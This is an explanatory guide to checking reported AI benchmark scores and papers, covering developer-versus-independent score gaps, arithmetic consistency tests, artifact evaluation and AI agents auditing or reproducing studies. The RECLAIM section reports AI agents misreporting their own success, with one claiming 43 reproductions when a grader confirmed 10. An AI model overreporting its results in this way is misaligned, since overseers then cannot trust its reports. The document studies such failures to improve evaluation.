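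| Parties differed by more than 5% of the scale on at least one metric | About 900 pairs with several parties | 7.2%, or about 65 |
| Organisations differed by more than 5% of the scale on the same metric | 181 groups of scores | 94, or 51.9% |
| At least one basic setting was missing | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric | 48,698, or 96.5% |

The first row shows that only one party reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs, so there is no second score to compare it with. That party is often an outsider, such as a public leaderboard, rather than the developer. For GPT-5, outsiders supplied 186 of the 213 results.

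The second and third rows look incompatible because most of the 900 pairs could not have shown a difference. Each of the 181 groups belongs to a single pair, so at least 700 pairs had no two scores on the same metric. Among the pairs that did, at least 65 in 181 (36%) had a large gap. The 7.2% figure is a share of all 900 pairs, so it makes agreement look much more common than it was.

Scores can differ widely even when they come from organisations that did not build the model, and a large gap alone does not show which score is wrong. On the mathematics test MATH-500, GPT-5 has a score of 84.7% from LLM Stats and 98.9% from Artificial Analysis. On the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, "Llama 3.2" has 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 is a family of models, the largest many times the size of the smallest, so the two organisations may have tested different ones.

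Some gaps may also come from errors in matching results by name. Reuel and colleagues checked 200 samples each of model and benchmark names and found that their software had identified 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks. If the software treats two different benchmarks as one, it can create a false disagreement. The 5% rule also doesn't account for chance, and two honestly reported runs of one model on a small test such as AIME'24 could easily differ by more than the rule allows.

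The basic settings in the last row are the temperature and the maximum answer length. For agents, they also include the harness, test plan and limits. On 180 pairs with scores from both sides, developers' entries contained 0.0% of the basic settings and outsiders' entries contained 16.6%. Some of these settings may have been in the original reports but left out when someone copied the scores into a database. The test plan and limits are missing for every agent result, probably because of how the database was filled as well as how people report results.

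The largest gap in Epoch AI's eight comparisons was 2.8 points, so none would count as a disagreement under the 5% rule. One careful tester running a simple test on a known model got close to the published scores, but scores often differ widely when many organisations produced them for their own purposes, with settings that nobody can now compare.

### Newer comparisons

A more recent estimate puts developers' scores 5.0 points above independent ones (95% interval 3.51 to 6.55). It comes from SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), for which Sam Donahue, a fellow in an AI safety research programme, matched 194 pairs of scores across 15 benchmarks. He found no significant difference in this gap between American and Chinese developers.

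The estimate depends heavily on how results were matched. SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that language models grouped the different names for each model and benchmark. They also judged whether two tests had used the same method when the sources did not record it. Because public results rarely include their settings, the language models must often have had little evidence for these judgements. Donahue's own audit of the project found 27 problems, including a bias towards reasoning versions of models and arbitrary cut-offs for outliers.

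The pair used to illustrate the method on the same page differs by 0.2 points and is described as typical of the overall average, which cannot be true because that average is 5.0. A gap of 0.2 might be typical of individual pairs, because the project describes the gaps as skewed, with some large ones pulling the average up. In that case, most developers' scores would need a correction smaller than five points, and a few would need a much larger one.

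Developers can also make a model look better through their choice of benchmarks, without misreporting any score. CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in 2026. DeepSeek's own data showed the model to be about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier, but on CAISI's benchmarks it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI's set included non-public tests, so developers could not have trained or tuned their models on those questions. Because the two sets of benchmarks differ, the result does not show that any of DeepSeek's scores was wrong.

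### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known disagreement between a developer's score and an independent test concerns OpenAI's o3 model. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 could solve more than 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Other models solved less than 2%. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had just released and found that it solved about 10%.

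Both scores appear to be accurate. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let a model use much more computation on each problem. BusinessGhana reports that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's later measurement.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a stronger harness or more computing power, and it ran 180 problems where Epoch AI ran 290. The choice of problems probably doesn't explain the whole gap. OpenAI's 25% on 180 problems is 45 right answers, while Epoch AI's 10% on 290 is 29. If the larger set included the smaller one, the released model solved fewer of the 290 problems than the earlier version solved of the 180.

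The model had also changed. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version on its own puzzles, said that every released version of o3 used less computing power than that version. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, the released model also did significantly worse on those puzzles. The 25% was therefore a fair report of how the earlier version scored, but a poor guide to how the released model would perform.

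The gap was larger for o3-mini, a smaller model. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that OpenAI measured 32% when it prompted the model to use a Python tool, while Epoch AI measured 11% in its own harness. Epoch AI suggested much the same reasons as for o3 and added that it did not fully know OpenAI's methods.

Neither o3 score is comparable with current ones, because Epoch AI has since corrected or removed many of the benchmark's problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released the second version of the benchmark on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. The new version has 338 problems.

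The strongest models have now solved nearly all of Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98%. Later that month, Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

### Whether agreement carries over to agents

GPQA Diamond is unusually easy for two parties to run the same way, because the model reads a question and picks an answer, which leaves few settings that could differ. Strong models also now score so close to the maximum that their results have little room to differ. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls the benchmark "clearly saturated".

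An agent test involves many more choices, such as which tools the model gets and how long it may work. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a blog post about a retest of the coding benchmark, reports that GPT-5.1 scored 68% in Epoch AI's harness, compared with the 76.3% reported by OpenAI. With 500 tasks per test, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.8 points even if the tests used separate tasks, so chance is unlikely to explain the 8.3-point gap.

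The post attributes the gap to the harness. This is plausible, since changing the harness has moved GPT-5's score on this benchmark by more than this gap, and ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra differed by even more. Running GPT-5.1 in both harnesses would show whether the harness explains the gap.

Developers also change their methods between releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* examines a table of SWE-bench Verified results that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 and finds that only two of the scores can be compared with each other. It also reports that when OpenAI tested o1 on AIME, a mathematics competition, it took the most common answer from 64 attempts, but for o3 it used 8 attempts. An outsider who copies a developer's latest method may therefore fail to match an older score, even if both measured correctly.

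Outside checks are also scarcer for agents. Reuel and colleagues found that developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Sometimes the developer's score is missing instead. CAISI tested how easily attackers could hijack agents running the Chinese model GLM-5.2, but the developer had published no agent security results for comparison.

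There is less evidence on agents than on GPQA Diamond, but it suggests larger gaps between developers' scores and independent ones. A reader who trusts a developer's multiple-choice score has no good reason to trust its agent score as much.

### What an independent tester can get wrong

Independent tests can also be inaccurate, and several of their known faults make a model look worse than it is, including a poor choice of provider. The Decoder reports that when Epoch AI tested the open-weight model GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond through 15 providers, it scored around 80% on the best and below 40% on the worst. A tester who used only one of the worst providers might have accused the developer of inflating its score.

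Failed requests can have a similar effect. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on 48 Tier 4 problems in July 2025, 8 of them ran into network errors or timeouts, and Epoch AI generally counted these as wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. If it had also solved all eight affected problems, which is very unlikely, it would have scored 19%.

Test limits set for one generation of models can lower the scores of the next. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the token limit for each FrontierMath problem tenfold because models were increasingly reaching it. It then reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models, so a low score from before the change may partly reflect the old limit. The interface may also affect scores. According to its description of its settings, Epoch AI runs OpenAI's models through an older OpenAI interface, although OpenAI has reported slightly better coding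 results with its newer one.

A developer's score and an independent score can agree and both be wrong if they rely on the same faulty answer key. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a fault in its grading of one Tier 4 problem and had to give credit to GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. Each of the 48 problems in the set is worth about two percentage points.

A tester that did not build the model may still have an interest in the result. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath problems. OpenAI also has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only after the o3 announcement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American AI to lead. In NIST's announcement of an earlier CAISI evaluation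 of DeepSeek models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates".

This kind of interest is a reason to examine the method, but it doesn't prove that the score is biased. xAI, the developer of Grok 4, paid Epoch AI for the Tier 4 test and supplied computing credits. Epoch AI kept control over publication, disclosed the payment and published the 2% score.

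## What a reviewer can check from the paper alone

Reuel and colleagues found that most published AI scores come from a single party, so a reviewer seldom has a second measurement to compare with the paper's. But a reviewer can use a calculator to test whether the numbers in the paper could all be true. It makes sense to start with single scores, which take a minute to check, and then move on to related scores, timings, and whether the abstract, text and tables agree.

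### Scores that a test cannot produce

Row D's 97.43% is impossible for a single run of 500 cases because each case counts for 0.2 percentage points, so the nearest possible scores are 97.4% (487 right) and 97.6% (488 right).

An average over several runs can change in smaller steps than the score from a single run. Allowing for rounding, 97.43% means anything from 97.425% to 97.435%. Over two runs, that is between 974.25 and 974.35 right answers out of 1,000, a range with no whole number in it. The same is true for three, four and five runs. Six runs could give 97.43%, because 2,923 right answers out of 3,000 is 97.433%. The authors may therefore have averaged at least six runs without saying so. Or they may have scored a different number of cases. If 33 of the 500 failed to run, for example, 455 right out of 467 also gives 97.43%. It is also possible that someone mistyped the number.

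A reviewer can check whether a reported average or percentage is possible given the sample size. In a group of ten people, for instance, no proportion can be 17%. *The GRIM Test* (Brown and Heathers, 2017) introduced this kind of check to psychology, where many averages come from whole numbers such as answers on a 1-to-7 scale. Brown and Heathers could apply the test, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", to 71 of 260 recent articles from leading journals. About half of those (36) appeared to contain at least one impossible average, and 16 contained several.

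The test gets weaker as authors round more. On 500 cases, only about 5% of all two-decimal percentages are possible, so a mistyped or invented one will usually fail. Half of all one-decimal percentages are possible, and so are all whole percentages. With 10,000 cases, every two-decimal percentage is possible. A reviewer also needs to use the right step size. If a benchmark gives half marks, scores on 500 cases move in steps of 0.1 points. If it weights some cases more heavily than others, the simple calculation doesn't apply.

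### Scores that have to fit together

The rates in row B, as calculated earlier, imply a precision of about 91% (98 of 108 alarms) instead of the printed 95%.

This may not be an error, because the 1% false-positive rate is rounded. The actual rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, which is 5 to 15 false alarms. With 5, precision is 98/103, or 95.1%. All three percentages can therefore be right, but only if the filter flagged exactly 5 harmless requests and the authors rounded 0.5% up to 1%. In that case, the filter turns away 0.5% of legitimate visitors, half the rate in the table.

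Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, turned this reasoning into a general method. If a reader knows how many positive and negative cases were in the test, the only unknowns are how many of each the system got right. Row B has 100 malicious and 1,000 harmless requests, so 101 × 1,001, or about 101,000, pairs of counts are possible. The method calculates the scores for each pair and keeps the pairs that match every reported score after rounding. If no pair is left, the scores cannot have come from that test. A faster version goes through the possible counts for the smaller class only and solves for the other count, which makes the search practical for millions of cases.

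*mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023) describes free software that checks whether reported scores are consistent with each other and with the experiment. It needs the scores, their rounding and a description of the experiment. One example in the paper has the same class sizes as row B. An accuracy of 0.8464, a detection rate of 0.81 and an F1 score of 0.4894 pass the check, because correctly classifying 81 positive and 850 negative cases would give those values. If the accuracy is changed to 0.8474, or the number of positive cases to 110, no counts of correctly classified cases would give the reported scores.

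A reviewer can check some relations between metrics by eye. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, point out that accuracy is a weighted average of the detection rate and the specificity, which is the share of negative cases classified correctly, so it must lie between them. For example, a filter with a detection rate of 98% and a specificity of 99% cannot be 99.5% accurate. F1 must lie between precision and the detection rate. For systems that predict quantities, the root mean square error is never smaller than the mean absolute error on the same cases.

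The weighted average can also be turned around to estimate what share of the test cases were positive:

share of positive cases = (accuracy − specificity) / (detection rate − specificity)

Fazekas and Kovács examined a paper on predicting premature births from electrical signals of the womb. Its dataset had 38 premature births among 300 recordings, or 13%. The paper reported an accuracy of 94.47%, a detection rate of 91.39% and a specificity of 97.33%. For these scores, the formula gives a share of premature births of (94.47 − 97.33) / (91.39 − 97.33), or about 48%, far above the dataset's 13%.

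Artificial examples, which the paper itself describes, probably explain the scores. The authors modelled them on the real examples and added them to raise the number of premature births to 244, or 48% of the enlarged dataset. Adding such examples to the training data is normal practice, but if they are made before the data are split, the test set contains near-copies of training cases. Fazekas and Kovács tried all 918 ways of dividing the original recordings for the test, and none could have produced the scores. With the artificial examples included, they found a division that could. Another team had already rebuilt 11 such prediction methods and concluded that creating artificial examples before the split was the most likely cause of the methods' near-perfect results.

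The formula is less useful for row B because the detection rate and specificity are only one point apart and rounding obscures the difference. Baygin and colleagues recommend calling such a case "not assessable" rather than "inconsistent".

### Averages over folds

Cross-validation usually splits the data into several equal parts, called folds, uses each fold once as the test set, and averages the scores. An average of several precisions may not match any single set of counts, so correct results can fail the simple test.

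Row B could be an example. Suppose its scores came from ten folds, each with 10 malicious and 100 harmless requests. In nine folds the filter raised no false alarms, so its precision was 100%. In the tenth it raised 10 true alarms and 10 false ones, so its precision was 50%. The average precision is 95%, as printed, even though the overall false-positive rate really is 1%. Baygin and colleagues tested the scores from a five-fold example, and the scores failed only when treated as if they came from one pooled test set.

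The software has a separate test for averages over folds, but it handles only accuracy, detection rate, specificity and the mean of the last two, so it could not settle the question of row B's precision. The authors could settle it in one line by giving the four counts.

### What consistency checks have found

Fazekas and Kovács report the largest result, which comes from research on finding blood vessels in photographs of the retina. Many papers used the same 20 test images, each a circular view of the eye inside a rectangular picture. About 30% of the pixels lie outside the circle and contain no vessels. Some authors counted these pixels, which raises accuracy and specificity, and others left them out, usually without saying which they had done. Kovács and Fazekas had tested the scores in 100 papers under both assumptions. About 30% of the scores fitted neither. Each of the rest fitted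 only one, which showed whether the authors had counted the pixels outside the circle. The test also showed that the papers' rankings compared scores of both kinds. This is arguably more serious than the impossible scores, because nobody could have detected it from any single score.

They also looked at ten highly cited papers on recognising skin cancer in photographs, of which seven gave enough detail to test. Two had no inconsistencies, and three had a few that might be typing errors. The scores in the other two did not fit the experiments described. In one of these, the mismatch arose because the authors had used a weighted average over both classes, which made their "sensitivity" equal to accuracy. Their arithmetic was right, but most readers would expect "sensitivity" to mean something else.

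In *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019) checked 49 papers on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. They found 262 inconsistent results out of 2,456 (10.7%), in 16 of the papers. Seven papers, including one of the 16, ran many significance tests without adjusting the threshold for the number of tests. In all, 22 of the 49 papers (45%) had at least one demonstrable error.

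That figure could be too high or too low. Shepperd and colleagues used an older tool, DConfusion, which Kovács and Fazekas warn can raise false alarms because it ignores averaging over folds. But about three in ten results came with too little information to check, and Li, Shepperd and Guo (2019), whose *A Systematic Review of Unsupervised Learning Techniques for Software Defect Prediction* supplied the 49 papers, caution that authors who report less may also make more mistakes. The papers were not a random sample, so the rate is weak evidence about AI research in general.

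### Timings and the limits of a machine

Timings have no natural step size, but they do have to obey a few laws.

Little's law connects speed, delay and the number of requests handled at once:

average number of requests in progress = requests per second × average seconds per request

Suppose row A also listed a throughput of 5,000 requests per second for the filter. At 2.3 ms each, the filter would have 5,000 × 0.0023, or 11.5, requests in progress on average, which is plausible on a machine with 16 cores. But if the paper describes a filter that takes one request at a time, it could handle at most 1 / 0.0023, or about 435, requests per second. A common innocent explanation for such a mismatch is that the 2.3 ms is the total time divided by the number of requests, rather than the delay for each request.

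Amdahl's law limits how much a program gains when only part of it gets faster. If that part takes up a fraction f of the running time and becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose a filter spends 80% of its time running its AI model and 20% reading requests. A model four times as fast makes the filter 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/4), or 2.5, times as fast. Even an infinitely fast model could not make it more than five times as fast. If the reported gain from the new model alone is sixfold, something else must have changed, or the two versions were measured differently.

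The third limit is how quickly memory can deliver data:

shortest possible time = data moved / memory bandwidth

A processor reading at 50 gigabytes per second needs at least 20 ms to read a 1-gigabyte model. If it has to do this for every request, each request takes far more than the 2.3 ms in row A. The 2.3 ms figure could still be correct if several requests share one reading of the model, or if each request uses only part of it. Row A doesn't give the machine or the model's size, so a reviewer cannot apply this test until the authors supply both.

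Percentages based on timings need a separate check because authors often divide by the wrong number. Heiser found a paper at a respected conference that reported an "82.89% slowdown" for an operation that went from 0.39 to 2.28 microseconds. The authors had divided the increase by the new time instead of the old one, which would have given 485%. The reviewers missed the mistake, and the authors later published a correction. In row A, the filter takes 21% less time than the earlier system, which is equivalent to working 26% faster, so it would be wrong to report "26% less time".

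Heiser also warns about changes in percentages. If the share of processor time lost to overhead rises from 6% to 13%, it has more than doubled, and calling that a 7% increase is wrong. Another trick is to measure progress from an old baseline. If one paper improved on a system by 20% and a later paper improves on the same system by 22%, the later paper improves on the best earlier result by only about 2%.

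### Abstract, text and tables

For the last check, which is slow but needs no formulas, the reviewer finds every number from the abstract in the body of the paper, adds up the columns of each table, and recalculates the percentages from the counts.

The June 2026 preprint by Reuel and colleagues gives 101,843 results and 10 interviews in its abstract, but 101,955 results and 12 interviews in its main text. Perhaps they collected more after writing the abstract. The result counts differ by about 0.1%, too little to affect any of the findings. Since preprints change, a reviewer should check the latest version before raising a mismatch.

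Papers about errors also contain errors. Shepperd and colleagues write that they could not check 823 results, but their table lists 715. They also give the share of papers with errors as 22 out of 49 in one place and 22 out of 35 in another, and their table supports the 49. Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026), in *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, examined 101 papers, 97 of which tested systems that sort code into categories. They give 17 of these 97 as 16.8%, but the correct figure is 17.5%. They probably divided by 101, which gives 16.8%. They also write that 50 papers were behind paywalls, but the counts in their table add up to 49.

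None of these slips changes a conclusion, and it would be unfair to treat them as signs of careless experiments. A mismatch matters more when a paper's main claim depends on the number, for example if a lead is 3 points in the abstract and 0.3 in the table.

Tables that include a calculated total are the easiest to check. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rates AI benchmarks with a weighted sum of three scores. For Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the sum is 0.3263 × 0.6608 + 0.3574 × 0.6299 + 0.3163 × 0.7710 = 0.6846, which matches the printed total. The other nine totals in the table also match to within 0.0001. Zhu and colleagues therefore did the calculation they describe, although readers can still disagree with their choice of scores and weights.

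### False numbers that pass

Row C passes every test in this section, because 50 out of 50 is a possible score and there is nothing to compare it with. An invented result of 97.4% in row D would have passed too. Anyone who invents four counts and calculates all the scores from them will produce a consistent row.

Reviewers also can't detect many honest mistakes from the paper alone. If a filter was trained on its own test data, or compared with a rival that ran with the wrong settings, its score is a real measurement from a flawed test. Checking the arithmetic can catch mistakes made after the measurement, but few of those made earlier.

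These checks also favour authors who report little, because a reviewer has far more chances to find a slip in a paper that prints all its counts, rates and individual runs than in one that gives only a rounded accuracy. A reviewer who marks down the more detailed paper for a typing error and lets the other pass is wrongly rewarding authors for reporting less.

### Reporting checklists

A checklist can prompt authors to report some of the missing facts. NeurIPS requires authors to answer each question on its checklist with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and a short justification. Besides the questions about error bars described earlier, the checklist includes one on whether the paper describes the computing resources needed to reproduce each experiment, such as processor type, memory and running time.

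Authors following the guidance also state whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, for instance on early or failed attempts. If a paper reports five runs of 10 hours each but the project used 2,000 hours, the authors tried a great deal that is not in the table. That is normal in research, but a reviewer has good reason to ask how they chose the version they reported.

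Checklist answers are self-reported too. If the answer about error bars is "yes", a reviewer can turn to the place it refers to and check whether the error bars are there and what they measure.

The evidence on whether lists of this kind change papers is not encouraging. Reuel and colleagues write that documentation filled in by hand is laborious, repeats work, and has not been widely adopted. Heiser's list of bad measuring habits had no visible effect on security papers in its first five years. But authors were free to ignore that list, whereas NeurIPS requires its checklist for submission, so the NeurIPS checklist may do better. Reporting elsewhere has room to improve, since only 32 of the 83 papers with repeated measurements in Destefanis and colleagues' audit gave any indication of spread.

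### AI systems as checkers

*ARA* (Riehl, Marin and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which about 19% of reviewers used language models in 2025 and more than 50% did in 2026. Riehl and colleagues built an AI agent that reads a paper and judges whether someone could repeat the work from the description alone.

The agent first maps the study, linking the data to the methods, the methods to the experiments, and the experiments to the tables and figures. It rates how fully the paper describes each item, from 1 (missing) to 4 (enough detail to rebuild it), and must support each rating with a quotation. It then calculates two scores between 0 and 1, one for the descriptions and one for the links. If the agent cannot trace a table to any described experiment, the link score falls. Row C has roughly this problem. The final score is the square root of the product of the two scores, so a paper with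 0.9 for its descriptions and 0.4 for its links gets 0.6.

Riehl and colleagues tested the agent on 213 articles from ReScience C, a journal that publishes attempts to repeat computational studies. On three sets of papers with known reproducibility ratings, its accuracy was 61%, which is too low to accept or reject a paper based on its output alone. It may still be useful for listing details a paper leaves out, since a reviewer can quickly check the paper for them.

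This tests how well AI judges reporting, not how well it finds wrong numbers. A paper with invented results and a thorough description could score highly. Riehl and colleagues mention other work in which language models detected inconsistencies in social science results, but also evidence that AI reviewers are less reliable on long manuscripts.

Finding arithmetic errors is a promising task for AI because a reviewer can confirm each one in seconds. It makes sense to have a language model collect the numbers and suggest which ones should agree, then use a calculator or mlscorecheck to test whether they do. The reviewer still has to confirm that the model interpreted the experiment correctly. If it mistakes an average over ten folds for the result of a single test, the software will report an inconsistency that isn't there.

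### Questions for the authors

Almost every failed check has several possible causes, and the authors usually know which one applies. Shepperd and colleagues, who planned to contact the authors whose papers they had found fault with, ask for "civility and professionalism" in this work because anyone can make mistakes. A good question shows the calculation, offers at least one harmless explanation, and asks for the fact that would settle the matter. For the invented table, a reviewer might write:

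- **Row A:** "Is 2.3 ms the time that one request waits, or the total time divided by the number of requests? Which machine did you use, and could you time the earlier system on it as well?"
- **Row B:** "From a 98% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, I get a precision of 90.7%, but the table gives 95%. Did you round the false-positive rate up from 0.5%, or average the precision over several folds? Please add the numbers of true and false alarms."
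- **Row C:** "How did you choose the 50 attacks, and are any of them variations on the same one? If you tried others, please include those results."
- **Row D:** "I cannot get 97.43% from one run of 500 cases. Is it an average of several runs, or did some cases fail to finish? Please give the number of correct answers and the number of cases for each run."

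## Rerunning the experiment

A reviewer with the files behind row D could search the filter's training data for the test cases. Those files belong to the artifact, which is the code, data, model weights and logs that authors release with a paper. A reproduction is an attempt by other people to get the reported result again, and it can range from running a script for five minutes to rewriting a whole system from its description.

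### Four levels of checking

| Level | What the checker does | A fault it could reveal in the invented filter |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the artifact | Reads the code, settings and logs without running the experiment | Test cases among the training data |
| Rerunning the authors' code | Runs the released filter on the released test cases | A score other than 97.43% |
| Retraining | Trains the filter again with the authors' code and data, then tests it | A result that came from one lucky training run |
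| Rebuilding from the paper | Writes new code from the description | A gain that depends on a bug, or on a step the paper leaves out |

More work does not always mean a better check. If the scoring script has a bug, rerunning it produces the same wrong number. Rebuilding it would probably produce a different number, but then the checker has to find out whose code is wrong. Some faults no rerun will reveal. Bishop (2026), in *Trust in data*, argues that in economics, where authors commonly publish their data and code, an analysis can reproduce perfectly and still be unjustified because the data are flawed or the method does not suit the question.

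A rerun may also start later in the process than readers assume. Some scripts recreate a table from numbers the authors saved earlier, without repeating the experiment. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that checked 64 psychology articles. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles when they started from the authors' final dataset, but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data.

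Inspecting a paper's code without rerunning it can reveal many discrepancies. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. The agent could retrieve code for 87 of them, but there were only 8 for which it found the code behind every result it traced. It reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code and differences between the method in the paper and the one in the code. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% of them wrong and another 8.3% trivial.

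### Artifact evaluation and its badges

Security conferences usually evaluate a paper's artifacts after accepting it. The authors submit their files with instructions, and a volunteer committee tries to follow the instructions, asking the authors for help when something breaks. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which runs ACM CCS, defines a set of badges for the outcome. USENIX Security and NDSS award similar ones.

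| Badge | What it certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The files are in a permanent public archive | Whether they run |
| Artifacts Functional | The files are documented, consistent and complete, and they run | Whether the output matches the paper |
| Results Reproduced | The evaluators obtained the main results with the authors' files | Whether the experiment was sound |

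ACM has a further badge, Results Replicated, for results that another team obtained without the authors' files.

If the invented filter earned the first three badges, readers would know that someone else had scored about 97.4% with it. But they would not know whether its authors had tuned it on the test cases, or whether the earlier system's 96.8% came from a fair test.

The main historical study, *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski et al., 2023), examined nearly 750 machine learning papers from leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. It found that artifacts were not significantly more available after the conferences introduced artifact evaluation, although Fayolle and colleagues later found that code had become more common in side-channel papers. Artifacts that had passed evaluation worked more often than the rest, but part of that difference may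 be self-selection, since authors with tidy code have more reason to submit it for evaluation.

*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes how the 2026 conference STAI-X made the check compulsory and gave most of the work to an AI agent. For each table and figure, submitting authors stated the command to run, the expected output, the running time and how far a rerun's results might differ. The agent spent up to 30 minutes on each, and people approved any request before it went to the authors.

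Of 133 tables and figures checked, 85 produced no fresh output. For 68 of those 85, the agent found no reason to ask the authors for anything. A check could fail because an experiment needed private data or five hours of computing, for example. Three of the 48 checks that produced output still required a correction or an explanation. The organisers raised 20 issues with ten papers and eventually closed all 20, some without a full reproduction.

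When Dong and colleagues repeated the audit of those ten papers with the authors' statements left blank, the agent flagged 72% of items as needing action, up from 58%. A reviewer who skips these statements will probably raise more complaints, some of them unnecessary. But authors can use the statements to excuse a real gap, so fewer complaints are not necessarily better.

### Four AI agents and 100 papers

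*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent test, covers rerunning, retraining and rebuilding. It gave four AI agents the same 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. Each paper had one target, set before any agent started, which was the reported experiment that needed the fewest resources while still supporting the main claim. For a paper on a method called SharpZO, the target was 79.42% accuracy on one set of images.

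They also set a limit on computing time for each paper, up to 96 hours on an H100 graphics processor. They could take only 20 of the 100 underlying estimates directly from the papers and had to work out the rest.

| What the authors released | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 14 (41%) |
| Code and data, no weights | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| No code | 33 | 5 (15%) |

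DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best in the first two groups and Muse Spark 1.2 in the last, where DeepSeek reproduced four papers. The groups are small, and each agent attempted each paper only once. DeepSeek reproduced 14 of 34 papers (41%) when everything was released, with a 95% Wilson interval of 26% to 58%, so its lower rate without weights could be chance. Its drop to 12% without code is too large to dismiss as chance.

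Salunkhe and colleagues had a separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, grade the attempts, because an agent's report of its own success is also a self-reported result. The grader read the logs and outputs and traced each number to the run that produced it. Copying the number from the paper scored zero. Agents declared success in 128 of the 400 attempts, while the grader confirmed 73 successes across all 400. Agents both overreported and underreported their success. MiniMax-M2.7 declared 43 successes and the grader confirmed 10, while DeepSeek declared 19 and the grader confirmed 27.

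The grading model didn't rerun anything, so it could only judge the evidence each run had left. Three people also split up the 396 attempts that had started and graded them without seeing the model's grades. Their grades and the model's agreed on which attempts had succeeded with an F1 score of 0.82, which is good, but a few verdicts in each group may be wrong.

### What a failed attempt is evidence of

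Most agents stopped early, so the 41% does not mean that 59% of papers with full releases are wrong. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing budget. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the agent rewrote the method without comparing any part of it with the paper's numbers. In 38, it measured the wrong released file, such as a different model from the one in the target. Five of MiniMax's failures came from software packages that had no ready-made version for the test machines' processors. DeepSeek ran into the same missing packages and, on one paper, built the package itself.

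The most ambiguous cases are the 76 attempts in which the agent followed the method faithfully but missed the target. Salunkhe and colleagues did not have anyone repeat the experiments by hand on the same machines, so they cannot tell whether these misses came from the agent's mistakes, differences in seeds and hardware, or errors in the papers.

People have done better without the authors' code, reproducing 162 of 255 papers (64%) in a long-running effort that Raff published in 2019. The papers and the standard were different, but the gap between 64% and 15% is hard to explain by the papers alone. Success also depends on which agent makes the attempt. Faraday, a fairly small model trained specifically to replicate papers, beat the general models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on unseen replication tasks (Hughes, 2026, *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*). *RECLAIM* left out Claude,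 GPT and Gemini agents because of their cost, so its rates probably understate what an agent could manage in late 2026.

Some of the problems did come from the papers. For seven of them, the released settings file or model description gave a different setting from the paper. A reviewer can raise a mismatch like that with the authors, but not a bare report that the agent could not rerun the experiment.

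### The ICML 2026 challenge

In a much larger effort from 15 July to 2 August 2026, Hugging Face and AlphaXiv invited anyone with a coding agent to reproduce papers from the machine-learning conference ICML. Participants published a logbook of commands, outputs and results for each attempt. The rules in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* required them to run a substantial experiment where feasible and label anything at reduced scale as "toy". A language model then used the logbook to judge each claim.

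*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The judge accepted at least one claim as verified in 51% of the papers. This is a weak standard because most papers make several claims, and only 266 papers (12%) reproduced in full. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers, and different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

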